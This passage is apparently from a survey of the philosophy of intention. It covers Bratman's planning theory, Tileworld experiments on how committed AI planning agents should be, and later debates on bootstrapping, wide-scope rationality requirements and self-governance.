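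In an invented example, an agent is heading for a 12-point hole 4 steps away, which needs two tiles that lie 1 and 3 steps from it. A hole's value is its points divided by the sum of the agent's distance to it and twice each tile's distance from it, so this hole's value is 12 ÷ (4 + 2 + 6) = 1. The agent deliberates only if a new hole is worth over 2 points more than its present one. A 15-point hole appears 10 steps away, with both its tiles 5 steps from it. The agent deliberates because the hole is worth 3 points more, but its value is 15 ÷ (10 + 10 + 10) = 0.5, so the agent keeps its plan and has wasted some time. Next, a 10-point hole appears 1 step away, with both its tiles 1 step from it. Its value is 10 ÷ (1 + 2 + 2) = 2, twice that of the present hole, but the agent ignores it because it is worth fewer points. With any test quick enough to be useful, an agent will sometimes deliberate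 needlessly and sometimes miss a better option.

David Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version of the Tileworld in 1991 and replaced the override with a schedule for reconsidering plans. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, their bold agent only when it had finished its current plan, and a third kind after a set number of ticks. Cariani reports that bold agents did better in worlds that changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering. Cautious agents did best in worlds that changed very fast.

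A made-up example shows how planning time and the rate of change affect the comparison between bold and cautious agents. Suppose a hole is 12 steps away, each step takes one tick, and each round of planning takes two. A bold agent, which plans once, arrives after 14 ticks, while a cautious agent, which plans before every step, needs 36. If the hole lasts for 20 ticks, only the bold agent fills it. But if the hole vanishes after 5 ticks, the bold agent keeps walking and reaches an empty spot at tick 14, while the cautious agent notices at tick 6 and can turn to something else. If planning took no time, replanning before every step would not slow the cautious agent down.

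Pollack later ran a larger set of experiments in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could earn extra points by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination (7,854 in all), each lasting 80,000 ticks. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan.

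More committed agents tended to score higher, though beyond a certain point more commitment brought no further improvement. The difference between the most and least committed agents was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at all nine rates of change between the slowest and fastest. It was clearest in the middle of the range, at 20 on a scale from 1 to 60.

The difference was not significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. In the slowest, scores varied a great deal from trial to trial, and an agent had time to think about most options anyway. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack explained the results in between by two losses that grow as the world speeds up. An agent loses more by stopping to think, which favours commitment, but it also loses more by ignoring a good opportunity, because it will complete a smaller share of the tasks.

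Pollack presented her results as confirming and extending those of Kinny and Georgeff, though she found no rate of change at which the least committed agent did better on average. One likely reason is that her most committed agent was less extreme than their bold one. It seldom reconsidered, but an important enough option could still trigger its override, whereas their bold agent would walk all the way to a hole that no longer existed. If this is right, cautious agents do better in a fast-changing world mostly because they notice a few serious changes, and an agent can do that without reconsidering at every tick.

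Cariani similarly expects a good override to do better than any timetable, because whether to reconsider should depend on what has changed, not just on how much time has passed. But he objects that comparing points works only for agents trying to score as many points as possible. An agent that just had to reach a certain total quickly might do better to fill a small hole nearby, even if it would ignore that hole when comparing points.

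### What the designers still had to decide

IRMA has a part for each of Bratman's main norms. The compatibility filter keeps plans consistent, the means-end reasoner keeps them coherent, and the plans are stable because the agent does not reconsider them unless something triggers the override. But the 1988 paper ends with a list of procedures still to be written. One would detect when a plan was about to become means-end incoherent, and another would check old plans against new beliefs.

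PRS dealt with coherence more simply, by looking for the means to a subgoal when it reached that subgoal. This worked well if the means were still available by then. If the program needed to prepare in advance, as the Sunday traveller needs to buy a ticket before she leaves for the airport, its programmer apparently had to write the preparation into the procedure. The programmer also had to specify which intentions should wait for which. When nothing favoured one procedure over another, PRS chose by a fixed rule, so it could not get stuck like Buridan's ass.

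Rao and Georgeff's logic makes consistency and agglomeration hold for every agent, whereas Bratman treats them as norms that people sometimes break. In the logic, an agent that intends one thing and also intends another automatically intends both together, and it can't intend a contradiction. It also intends every logical truth, including that it will either rain tomorrow or not, which Rao and Georgeff acknowledged as a defect common to logics of this type. In Bratman's theory, someone can intend to take the afternoon limousine and to meet her friend at the same hour, and we can criticise her for it, but the logic can't represent her.

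Rao and Georgeff left the choice of commitment strategy to the system's builder because they thought the right strategy for landing aircraft might be wrong for another job. The Tileworld results support this view, since the value of commitment varied with how fast the environment changed.

### Bratman's conjecture about designers

A designer who chooses a strategy because it works well in tests is judging it by its results, as Bratman had judged people's habits of reconsideration. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman conjectured that the designer could take this approach further than a reflective person can. He had restricted his theory for people because of Smart's problem about following a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good.

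The designer doesn't face this difficulty. She compares strategies by their long-run results and installs the one she prefers, and she doesn't have to decide in each case whether to follow it. The machine follows the strategy, but it didn't adopt it for its results and doesn't need to check whether each case is an exception. The designer can therefore reasonably install the strategy that works best overall, even if it sometimes keeps the machine to a plan that is obviously worse in a particular case.

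Bratman rejected McClennen's resolute choice for reflective people but allowed that it might be a good strategy for some machines. Suppose the billionaire with the toxin made his offer to a machine, and drinking would put it out of service for a day. Its designer could build it to form the intention at midnight and not reconsider. It would pass the test, earn the million dollars and drink. Once it had the intention, single-minded commitment would be enough to make it drink, because drinking would still be possible the next afternoon. An open-minded machine would drop the intention if drinking was no longer one of its goals by then, and an accurate test would detect this in advance.

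Bratman's argument applies to reflective agents whatever they are made of, so Smart's problem would apply to a reflective machine too. Bratman and his co-authors suggested a small step toward such a machine in their 1988 paper. They thought an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive if it was spending too much time on fruitless deliberation and more sensitive if it was missing too many opportunities. Such an agent would judge its habits by their results, but it would not yet consider whether to follow them in a particular case.

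People can also be in the designer's position towards other people. In Holton's story of the perverse god, parents can choose their children's upbringing purely by its results, but a child who grows up reflective may still ask why she should go through with the suffering once she has what she needs.

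## Whether the norms have any force of their own, 1991 to 2009

A reflective adult can ask the same kind of question about plan consistency. Suppose that on Monday a woman intends to spend all of Saturday at a museum and also to spend all of it on a boat trip, though she believes she can't do both. She hasn't bought a ticket for either or told anyone. On Thursday the boat company cancels the trip, and on Saturday she goes to the museum. Her conflicting plans did no harm, but most people would say something was wrong with them from Monday to Thursday.

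On Bratman's two-tier pragmatic account, someone with inconsistent plans lacks a habit that is useful in the long run, even if consistency would have gained her nothing this week. But Smart's objection to rule utilitarians applies here too. If consistency is worth having only for its results, and it has no good results this week, why should she be consistent this week?

### The bootstrapping objection

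The most direct answer would be that intentions give people reasons. If the woman's plan to visit the museum gave her a reason to keep Saturday free, she would ignore that reason by planning a boat trip. Similarly, a person who neglected the means to her end would ignore a reason to take them.

Bratman rejected this answer early on, because it allows bootstrapping. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, illustrates the problem with a man who would acquire a reason to drink petrol just by intending to fill his stomach with liquid of any kind. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, held that a would-be murderer who makes it his goal to kill his victim does not thereby gain any reason to poison him, not even a weak one that the value of the victim's life far outweighs.

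The objection also applies to ordinary decisions. Bratman imagined a person who judges one option better but decides on another out of weakness. If her decision gave her a new reason for the means to the worse option, that reason might tip the balance toward an option she thinks she shouldn't have chosen.

Broome's example was someone who miscalculates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her reasons for going to Paris weigh 49 and her reasons for staying at home weigh 51, but she adds them up wrongly and decides to go. If the decision itself had a weight of 3, the case for Paris would rise to 52, and she ought to go even after finding her mistake. Broome thought she should surely change her mind, provided she has invested nothing in the trip.

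These examples don't settle the matter, though many philosophers treat the objection as decisive. The murderer's decision is wicked and the other two are weak-willed or mistaken, so the examples don't show that sound decisions create no reasons. Someone who thinks decisions create reasons can also say that when the traveller discovers her mistake, she gains a reason to reconsider that outweighs any reason her decision gave her. And some attitudes do seem to create reasons. A person who comes to love someone has reasons to look after him that she didn't have before, and she may lose them if she stops loving him. Anyone who relies on the objection has to explain why intentions are different.

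These replies leave open whether a well-made decision can break a tie between two equally good highways, but they don't help much to explain means-end coherence. A murderer who intends to poison his victim but never buys poison is as incoherent as a cook who intends to bake bread but never buys flour. If only sound decisions create reasons, the murderer has no reason to buy the poison, so his incoherence must have some other explanation.

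### Wide-scope requirements

Broome and the philosopher R. Jay Wallace tried to explain the muddle without giving the murderer a reason to buy poison. They relied on a distinction of scope. The principle that people have reason to take the necessary means to their ends could mean either of two things:

- Narrow scope: if you intend the end, you have reason (to take the means).
- Wide scope: you have reason (to take the means if you intend the end).

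On the narrow reading, the murderer's intention gives him a reason to buy poison. On the wide reading, he has a reason to avoid combining the intention to poison someone with not buying the poison. He can avoid this by buying the poison or by giving up the murder.

Rippon uses an argument about a cat to show that it doesn't automatically follow from his intending the murder that he has a reason to buy the poison. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But even when the cat is on the mat, it isn't *necessary* that something is on the mat, because the cat could have been in the garden.

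A wide-scope consistency requirement likewise lets the woman give up either the museum or the boat trip. She can also give up her belief that they conflict, if she learns that the boat returns early enough for both. The requirement therefore can't give her a reason to carry out a bad plan.

The woman with two plans for Saturday can agree that rationality requires her to revise something and still ask whether she has any reason to do so. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, pointed out that requirements come from many sources. Convention, for example, requires people to shake hands with the right hand. Someone who offers her left hand has acted incorrectly by that convention, but showing that she had a reason to follow it takes another argument. Broome had earlier written that people *ought* to do what rationality requires, which implied that they have reason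 to. He now called this careless and left open whether they do.

### Raz's argument about means

Raz argued that means-end coherence needs no norm of its own. He began with reasons that don't depend on what anyone intends. If a person has a reason to do something, and no other reason defeats it, she has reason to follow any one, but only one, of the plans that would make it possible. He called this the facilitative principle. If Raz has an undefeated reason to be in Oxford, he has reason to fill his car with petrol and drive there, take the train, or ask a friend for a lift.

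These reasons don't depend on a person's ends. Raz's example is Annabel, who cares only about her career and not at all about feeding her two-year-old. She has a reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to deny that she also has a reason to buy food. The murderer has killing as his end but no reason to kill, so the principle gives him no reason to buy poison. On Raz's view, reasons for taking means come from whatever makes the end worth pursuing.

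They also depend on circumstances. Someone may have a reason to visit her grandmother on Easter Island today, but if a strike has grounded the planes, she has no reason to buy a ticket.

Raz then argued that a wide-scope reason would bring bootstrapping back. Applied to the murderer, his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the murderer has a reason to see to it that he either gives up his intention or buys the poison.
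2. People have reason to do what would bring them into conformity with their reasons.
3. Buying the poison would bring him into conformity with this one.
4. So he has a reason to buy the poison.

Since the agent has no such reason, Raz concluded that the agent doesn't have the wide-scope reason either. His argument avoids the fallacy about the cat, but it relies on the idea that a reason to bring about one of two things is also a reason to bring about each of them. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, finds this idea plausible. If someone has a reason to buy milk and the shop stocks two brands, she seems to have a reason to buy the first and a reason to buy the second, though no reason to buy both. "Ought" works differently, because if she ought to buy milk, it doesn't follow that she ought to buy either brand in particular.

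Broome replied with a counterexample in which you have an undefeated reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could avoid hunger by eating the tasty lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. Raz's reasoning implies that you have a reason to kill yourself, but Broome thought you clearly have no such reason.

Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, stood by the principle, arguing that strong reasons against doing something don't show that there is no reason for doing it. He asked readers to imagine someone whose only reason to stay alive is to water a flower this evening, and doubted that they would still be so sure. Rippon sided with Broome and argued that Raz had misunderstood what it means to have a reason to do one thing or another.

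A reason to kill oneself to avoid hunger sounds about as absurd as a reason to poison an innocent man. If Raz can accept the first as real but tiny, he can't reject the second just because it sounds absurd. He could say that avoiding hunger has some value and the murderer's end has none. That may well be right, but it is a theory about where reasons come from, and someone who thinks intentions give reasons will reject it.

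### What is wrong with an incoherent planner

If a bad end gives no reason to take the means to it, Raz still has to explain why incoherent people seem irrational. He imagined a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but who, when asked, says she never intends to make one. She is making some mistake whether or not the car is worth buying.

Raz's explanation builds on Bratman's idea of judging people by the processes behind their intentions. The woman's capacity to recognise and respond to reasons isn't working properly on this occasion. She may be lucky not to end up with the car, but this doesn't make her thinking any better.

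Raz argued that this capacity is subject to the same standards whether a person is thinking about ends or means. Suppose one teacher believes that she ought to care how well she teaches, but doesn't care. Another does care, and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but doesn't write any. Both are weak-willed, although the first fails to adopt an end and the second fails to take a means. A chronic ditherer can likewise fail to choose an end or fail to pursue one. Raz concluded that no distinct set of standards governs reasoning from ends to means.

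This last step seems too quick, because mistakes with the same cause can break different rules. A tired clerk may misspell a name and add up a column wrongly, but spelling and arithmetic are still different subjects. The two teachers may both be weak-willed, but only the one who cares about her teaching has an end without the means to it.

Raz also denied that it is always irrational to lack an intention to take necessary means. Someone may decide to visit a friend in Covent Garden without yet intending to get there in any particular way. Someone may intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years and drop the idea after ten, without ever having planned how to do it. A smoker who intends to give up may believe that the only way is to stop all at once, and still be working up the nerve to do it.

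These cases show that the requirement is false when stated without reference to time. They are less of a problem for Bratman's and Broome's versions, which already allow for means that can wait. The future retiree has plenty of time, so he satisfies both.

Schroeder raised a more serious problem. If there is any reason to function properly, then by Raz's own principle there is a reason to do what proper functioning involves. For the murderer, that includes buying the poison, as long as he still intends the murder. So Raz seems to be left with the bootstrapped reason he was trying to avoid.

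Raz answered that a capacity can be valuable without every use of it being valuable. Hearing is good to have, but it doesn't follow that hearing each particular sound is good. If a man's goal is murder, there is no value in his pursuing it rationally. Raz added that people don't normally take the means to their ends in order to be rational. A father who has to go to the shop for his baby's milk goes because he has a reason to get the milk. It would be odd to say that avoiding irrationality is another reason for him to go.

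This answers Schroeder but concedes much to the sceptic. The woman with the conflicting Saturday plans may be functioning badly by the standards of rationality and yet have no reason to do anything about it.

Schroeder instead questioned whether the murderer really has no reason. He suggested telling someone that she has a reason to eat her car. This sounds false. It sounds slightly less crazy once she hears that the car contains her recommended daily amount of iron, and less crazy still if the speaker admits that this is about as poor as reasons get. When people hear that there is a reason to do something, they assume that it is one worth considering. So when they are convinced that there is *no* reason to do something, this may show only that any reason is very weak. The murderer might have a reason to buy poison, but one too weak to matter.

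Rippon points out a difficulty for views of this kind. People who are good at pursuing worthless ends seem rational in a way he calls clever, and people who intend such ends but neglect the means seem obtuse. If the reasons involved are so weak that nobody notices them, it is hard to see why responding to them should make a person seem rational, or why clever and obtuse people should be so easy to tell apart. Rippon's side of the argument seems stronger to me, because a tiny reason might explain why the murderer would be very slightly wrong not to buy poison, but not why he would be so obviously muddled.

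### Letting the world decide

Raz was mainly concerned with means and ends. In 2008 the philosopher Niko Kolodny's *The Myth of Practical Consistency* challenged the norm of consistency, which in outline requires a person not to intend one thing, intend another, and believe that she can't do both. Kolodny accepted that people with conflicting intentions have usually gone wrong somewhere, but denied that they go wrong simply because the intentions conflict. Bratman groups this view with Raz's as the myth theory, which holds that there is no norm of coherence among intentions as such, only reasons for and against them.

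Kolodny therefore needed an error theory, which explains why people believe in a norm that doesn't exist. For example, if someone believes that a shop closes at five and also that it closes at six, her evidence can't adequately support both, so she has at least one belief she shouldn't have. The conflict is only a sign of that mistake, but people can easily take it for the mistake itself.

For intentions, the theory can take two forms. In the first, a person whose intentions conflict actually has reason not to have at least one of them. The second concerns her reasons as she sees them. If the woman thinks the museum is clearly the better choice, then in her own view she shouldn't intend to take the boat. The second form explains more easily why we call her irrational, since a person can fail to do what she has reason to do just because she is badly informed.

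Ties are difficult for the theory in either form. If the museum and the boat trip are equally good, and she knows this, she has sufficient reason to choose either, so neither intention is a mistake on its own. An error theorist has to appeal instead to the drawbacks of her intending both. She can carry out only one, so any time or money she spends on the other is likely to be wasted, and preparing for both may stop her from doing either. This is usually a good reason not to intend both.

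It isn't always a good reason, however, because people sometimes do well to pursue two aims that they can't achieve together. Hugh McCann had argued in 1991 that a person can rationally intend both in such cases, and Kolodny followed him in treating them as exceptions. Suppose someone makes offers on two houses but can afford only one. She will buy whichever she can get first and withdraw the other offer. Meanwhile, she arranges a survey of each and negotiates hard over both. It would be foolish to drop one offer just to make her aims consistent.

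Bratman can say, as he does of the player of the linked video games, that she is trying to buy each house but intends only to buy one of the two. McCann's objection to this kind of answer was that her attitude to each house functions as an intention. It guides what she does and leads her to look for means, so refusing to call it an intention seems to protect the norm by definition.

But she doesn't plan on owning either house in particular. She doesn't order curtains for one of them or tell her friends that she is moving there. On Bratman's theory, supporting further plans like these is a large part of what an intention does, so the disagreement is about more than the word "intention". Kolodny could reply that she holds back only because ordering curtains for a house she may not get would be wasteful. If so, her reasons for holding back are ordinary ones, and a separate norm of consistency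 adds nothing to them.

The woman with two plans for Saturday is a harder case for Kolodny. She had settled on spending the whole day in one place and also on spending it somewhere else, whereas the house-buyer was trying for two things and waiting to see which would work out. If this caused her no trouble, the error theory implies that she did nothing wrong, or at most that one of her intentions was idle. Kolodny would attribute our contrary impression to the many cases in which conflicting plans do cause trouble. That is possible, but the impression persists even when we are sure there will be no trouble.

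Kolodny also doubted that anyone could find a good reason to be coherent for its own sake. He thought it outlandish to set "psychic tidiness" alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge as something worth having in itself. Anyone who defends the norms therefore has to say what is good about coherent plans apart from what they help people do.

### Deriving the norms from belief

Cognitivists about intention norms accept that the norms have force but think it comes from norms on belief. Gilbert Harman proposed a cognitivist view in 1976, and J. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya later developed others. On Harman's view, a person who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Velleman went further and treated an intention as a kind of belief that tends to make itself true.

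If intending involves this belief, the demand for consistency follows quickly. The woman believes that she will spend Saturday at the museum, that she will spend it on a boat, and that she can't do both. These beliefs can't all be true. Inconsistent beliefs are open to criticism even when, like hers, they do no harm.

Means-end coherence takes a little more work. Suppose that by half past six on Sunday the traveller to San Francisco can reach the airport only by cab. She would then have these beliefs:

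1. She will fly this evening, which she believes because she intends to.
2. She will fly only if she now intends to take a cab.
3. She doesn't intend to take a cab.

These beliefs can't all be true either. She can restore consistency by intending to take the cab or by giving up the flight, so the requirement has wide scope. The requirement also applies to immoral ends. A murderer who intends to use poison but does not intend to get any has inconsistent beliefs about what he is going to do, but this gives him no reason to get poison.

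Bratman's first worry is about a man who intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home but doubts he will remember. Suppose he also intends to ride straight home to let in a plumber, and knows he can't do both. His plans conflict, but his beliefs may all be consistent, because he doesn't believe he will stop at the bookstore. If he is irrational, inconsistent beliefs can't explain why.

A cognitivist can say that the man doesn't intend to stop at the bookstore and only hopes or means to try. This is hard to accept if he has put the bookstore into his plans for the afternoon, brought a list of books and chosen a route that passes the door. A cognitivist can also say that intending involves a weaker belief. According to Raz, Wallace assumed only that a person who intends to do something believes it is *possible* that she will. The forgetful man believes it is possible that he will stop at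 the bookstore.

Wallace's weaker belief still accounts for means-end coherence, because someone who neglects the means has conflicting beliefs. She believes that it is possible for her to fly, that this is possible only if she intends to take a cab, and that she doesn't intend to take one. But the weaker belief doesn't account for plan consistency. The man with conflicting intentions can consistently believe that it is possible for him to stop at the bookstore, possible to ride straight home, and impossible to do both.

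Raz had another objection to Wallace. Suppose an incoherent planner does falsely believe she can do what she intends. For most people such a belief is a nuisance because they waste effort attempting the impossible, but the incoherent planner wastes none because she isn't taking any steps toward her end. If the false belief were all that was wrong with her, her failure to act on it would be a "saving grace" rather than the problem it was supposed to be.

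Bratman also pointed out that people can be wrong about what they intend. Suppose a woman intends to go abroad in June and knows she has to renew her passport. She decided in March to renew it, but the intention lapsed without her noticing. She still believes she intends to renew it, so her beliefs about the trip are consistent. But her plan now lacks a necessary means, and the cognitivist explanation doesn't account for this fault.

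The cognitivist can reply that she is still open to criticism, because being wrong about one's own mind is a failure in one's beliefs. Bratman answers that this is the wrong criticism, since misjudging what one intends is a different fault from intending an end without intending the means. The cognitivist might instead say that she is mistaken but not irrational, like someone who wrongly thinks she has already posted the form. This reply has some force. If she found out about the lapse and still did nothing, she would clearly be irrational, but her beliefs would then be inconsistent too.

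Some inconsistency is also acceptable in beliefs but not in plans. Suppose a person has fifty unrelated plans for the year and is 95 per cent confident of carrying out each one. She might reasonably believe of each plan that she will carry it out. But her chance of carrying out all fifty is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so she should also believe that she will fail at something. These beliefs are sensible even though they can't all be true. Her plans still need to fit together, because she has to arrange one year around them. The standard for plans therefore seems stricter than the standard for beliefs, which makes it difficult to derive the first from the second.

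Raz went further and denied that there is any reason to avoid contradictory beliefs as such. He thought the only trouble with them is that at least one is false, and a person who discovers the contradiction may still not know which. His example was the paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, and a single grain isn't a heap. These claims can't all be true, but Raz thought a person may go on believing all of them until philosophers find the false one.

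If Raz is right, cognitivists have derived the norms on intention from a norm that has no force of its own either. Schroeder was not convinced. He suspects that when someone insists that one thing is true and that a second follows from it, but denies the second, something more is wrong with her than a single false belief. The paradox of the heap is a special case, because giving up any of its claims would be so awkward. Schroeder's suspicion seems right, but it supports only the idea that consistency matters for beliefs. It doesn't show that the forgetful man's plans have to be consistent because of what he believes.

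Bratman concluded that the norms on intention are practical norms and need a practical defence. By 2009 he was arguing that people have a reason to follow them because coherent plans are part of governing one's own life.

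## Self-governance as the ground of the norms, 2009 to 2018

The woman who planned to spend Saturday both at a museum and on a boat came to no harm, so if her plans were irrational, their fault must be something that doesn't depend on harm. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman (2009) proposed that she wasn't governing her own life in that area as long as her plans conflicted. He argued that people normally have a reason to govern themselves, and that this gives them a reason to be consistent and coherent in the particular case as well as a reason to have good habits. He developed this view over most of the next decade and collected the results in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018).

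Bratman kept the pragmatic account as an argument for being a planning agent, but it doesn't explain why the woman should sort out these two plans this week.

### Where a person stands

Bratman started from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's discussion of an addict who hates his addiction. The addict opposes his craving, so if it leads him to take the drug, he hasn't governed himself. Self-governance depends on "where (if anywhere) the person himself stands", a phrase Bratman quotes from Frankfurt.

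For Bratman, a person's standpoint consists of the ends, plans and policies that together make up where she stands on a practical question. It can include policies about weights, such as a mother's policy of giving time with her children double weight when she compares jobs. A person governs herself at a time, which Bratman calls synchronic self-governance, if her standpoint guides her choice, her choice accords with it, and it is coherent enough to make clear where she stands. Bratman wanted to avoid explaining self-governance by a little person in the head who controls her choices, since we would then have to explain what makes that little person self-governing.

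Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, and Shemmer (2025), in *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, both reconstruct the argument from self-governance to the norms. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A person has a reason to govern her own life.
2. She governs herself on a question only if where she stands on it guides what she does, so there has to be a place where she stands.
3. If she intends one thing and also intends something she believes to be incompatible with it, there is no clear place where she stands on it. The same is true if she intends an end but doesn't intend a means that she believes she must now intend.
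4. So while her plans are inconsistent or incoherent in this way, she isn't governing herself on that question.
5. So she has a reason, in this very case, to avoid that combination of attitudes.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. The woman seems to make going to the museum part of her standpoint by planning on it, but she also seems to exclude it by planning on the boat, which she believes would keep her from the museum. If a friend asks whether she is for or against going to the museum on Saturday, she has no clear answer, because in Bratman's view there is "as yet no fact of the matter". The traveller who still has no way of getting to the airport at half past six is in a similar position, because she intends to fly but her plans leave out something she believes flying now requires.

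Conflicting wishes don't have this effect. Bratman told Stanford News (2018) that he could wish both to be a millionaire and not to spend much time earning money. Neither wish settles what he will do, so he can have both and still take a definite stand on his career.

The argument also covers the cases that posed problems for cognitivism. The forgetful man's plans for the bookstore and the plumber conflicted even though his beliefs were consistent, so he had no clear stand on whether to stop at the bookstore. The woman who wrongly believed that she still intended to renew her passport had a gap in her plans despite that belief.

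Bratman gets from a general reason for coherence to a reason in the particular case by treating coherence as part of self-governance. A habit of consistency is a means to getting things done, and on some days a person would get just as much done without it. But if a coherent standpoint is part of governing oneself, she can never govern herself on a question without one. This avoids Smart's problem, which arose because a generally useful rule can fail to be useful in a particular case.

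Brunero grants step 1 for the sake of argument. Bratman came to think it needed support, partly because of his view of reasons. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he used a model, adapted from Bernard Williams and Mark Schroeder, that ties a person's reasons to her ends. On this model, if she didn't care about governing herself, it would be unclear whether she had a reason to do so. Bratman's later work is largely about whether a planning agent can rationally not care about self-governance.

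### Bootstrapping and tidiness again

The reason in step 5 has wide scope, so a murderer who intends to poison someone but hasn't planned to get any poison can act on it by giving up the murder. He would have a reason to get poison only if he had no other way to become coherent.

Kieran Setiya described a smoker who can change neither his intention to smoke nor his belief that, in order to smoke, he must intend to buy a pack. He can be coherent only by intending to buy one. So if he ought to be coherent, and ought to do whatever is necessary for that, he ought to intend to buy cigarettes. This looks like bootstrapping, since the conclusion that he ought to intend to buy something harmful depends on an intention he would be better off without.

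Bratman accepted that the smoker violates the norm but denied that he has any reason to comply with it. People have a reason to govern themselves only where they can, and Bratman took an intention that no reflection could change to be something like a compulsion. The smoker is then much like Frankfurt's addict. He can't govern himself with respect to smoking, so he has no reason of self-governance to be coherent about it, and therefore no such reason to get cigarettes. This is why Bratman claimed in the 2009 paper only that there is *normally* a reason to conform.

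An ordinary murderer can change his mind, so this reply doesn't apply to him. For him, Bratman's answer works only if a reason carries over to *necessary* means and no further. If, as Raz holds, a reason to bring about one of two things is also a reason for each of them, then the murderer does have a reason of self-governance to buy poison.

Bratman had a more direct answer to Kolodny's complaint about "psychic tidiness". He agreed with Kolodny and Raz that if the norms only kept a mind tidy, it would be unclear why anyone should care about them. But he thought people do care about running their own lives, and he told Stanford News that coherence is "not only useful, it is essential to our self-governance". Self-governance also seems a much more plausible entry than tidiness on Kolodny's list of things worth having in themselves.

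Bratman allowed exceptions. In 2009 he described inconsistent intentions and means-end incoherence as always *pro tanto* irrational, which means that they count against a person's rationality as far as they go, though something else may excuse them. His later notes mention three kinds of exception:

- **Trivial cases**, in which presumably too little depends on the conflict for it to matter.
- **Tragic cases.** Bratman cites William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a Nazi doctor makes a mother choose which of her two children will be killed. It would be harsh to call her irrational if she could find no single place to stand.
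- **Cases like the paradox of the preface**, in which an author believes each sentence in her book but also believes that there is a mistake in it somewhere. The person with fifty plans for the year may likewise be right to keep them all.

### What has to connect one moment with the next

The argument so far concerns a single time. The norm of stability applies over time, so to support it Bratman needed an account of diachronic self-governance, which is governing one's action over time by one's own standpoint.

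A person who governs herself over time must at least govern herself at the relevant times along the way. Ulysses manages himself successfully when he has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without steering towards them. But when the sirens sing, the ropes, not his standpoint, determine what happens, so Bratman doesn't count this as self-governance over time.

A series of self-governed moments isn't enough for self-governance over time either. Suppose Sartre's student decides to stay with his mother, then reconsiders and decides to join the Free French, though he has learned nothing new and still finds the two options incomparable. He governs himself each time, because he acts on a basic value that he doesn't believe the other one outweighs. Yet he doesn't seem to be governing himself across the switch. Bratman calls this kind of switching *shuffling*, a term he owes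 to the philosopher Richard Kraut.

Bratman thought the missing element was the links that plans create. When someone carries out a plan over months, her intentions refer to one another. Her intention for today builds on what she decided last week and leaves certain things for next week. Her earlier decisions give her problems to solve and rule out some of the solutions. On Bratman's plan-theoretic model, self-governance over time involves such links between the times at which she governs herself. When the student switches, he breaks links that he would have preserved by staying.

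Because plans have levels, the links can hold at one level and break at another. Suppose someone working toward a law degree changes her specialism from criminal law to tort law. Her plan to get the degree still connects what she did before the change with what she does afterwards. If she has learned something that gives her conclusive reason to change, staying with criminal law would be stubborn, and she wouldn't be governing herself even at the time. But if she could have stayed with criminal law and governed herself at every point, the change makes her somewhat less self-governing over time, even though she keeps her larger plan.

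The student may also have a larger plan, such as giving due regard to duties of loyalty, that would survive his switch. But he could have kept both that plan and his decision to stay, so by shuffling he governs himself less than he might have.

Someone who thinks that constant rethinking is a form of freedom will ask why these particular links matter. Bratman's first argument, which he had put forward in similar form in 2012, relied on what intentions are for:

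1. Intentions and plans have the function of settling practical questions in a way that supports the links found in planned activity over time.
2. A planning agent's self-governance over time involves her plans playing out their function over time.
3. So her self-governance over time involves those links.

Bratman adapted step 2 from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who had made a similar claim about personal identity. On theories descended from Locke, a person stays the same person over time because her memories, intentions and other mental states connect one time with another. Shoemaker observed that these connections consist in such states functioning as they normally do.

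Bratman later decided that the argument was inconclusive, because step 1 is open to challenge. Perhaps an intention has the function of supporting these links only as long as the person judges that her reasons strongly favour the plan. This weaker description fits nearly all everyday planning just as well. But the student judges that his reasons only weakly favour staying, so on the weaker description his intention could lapse without failing in its function. The two descriptions differ in exactly the disputed cases, so we can't settle which is right by looking more closely at what intentions do.

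### Acting together with oneself

For a second argument, Bratman turned to his work on how people act together. Suppose two neighbours decide to build a fence between their gardens. In Bratman's account, they share an intention to build it if the following conditions hold:

- **(A) Interlocking intentions.** Each intends that they build the fence, partly by way of the other's intention as well as her own. A neighbour who plans to trick the other into helping doesn't meet this condition.
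- **(B) Responsiveness and mesh.** Each intends that they will respond to each other as they go, and that their more detailed plans will fit together. They can't build it if one insists on wood and the other on brick.
- **(C) Interdependence.** Each correctly believes that each of them will keep the intention only if the other does.
- **(D) Expected success.** Each believes that if they both keep the intention, they will build the fence.
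- **(E) Openness.** All this is out in the open between them.

Bratman offered these as sufficient for a strong form of shared intention, and allowed for weaker forms. He then asked whether something similar holds between one person's intentions at different times. In his example, a candidate expects to be under time pressure in an interview this evening, so this morning she decides on a strategy for answering the questions she anticipates and works out some of the details. The evening goes as she expected, and she fills in the remaining details and follows the strategy.

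Her intentions interlock, as in (A). This morning she expects to still have the intention this evening, in updated form, and she means to answer the questions by acting on it then. She doesn't imagine that this morning's decision will "reach its ghostly hand over time" and move her lips tonight. This evening she means to follow through on what she decided this morning.

For (B), suppose she decided in the morning to deal briefly with a gap in her career and then talk about recent work, without choosing which work. She intended her later choice to fit this outline. In the evening she picks a project and intends it to fit the outline. So at both times she intends the earlier and later details to mesh.

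This only partly matches (C). She decided on the strategy this morning because she expected to stand by it if nothing surprising happened, so her earlier intention depends on her expectation about the later one. In some cases she will also know this evening that she wouldn't be following this strategy if she hadn't decided on it earlier. But she might have come up with the same strategy in the interview anyway, and then her later intention wouldn't depend on the earlier one.

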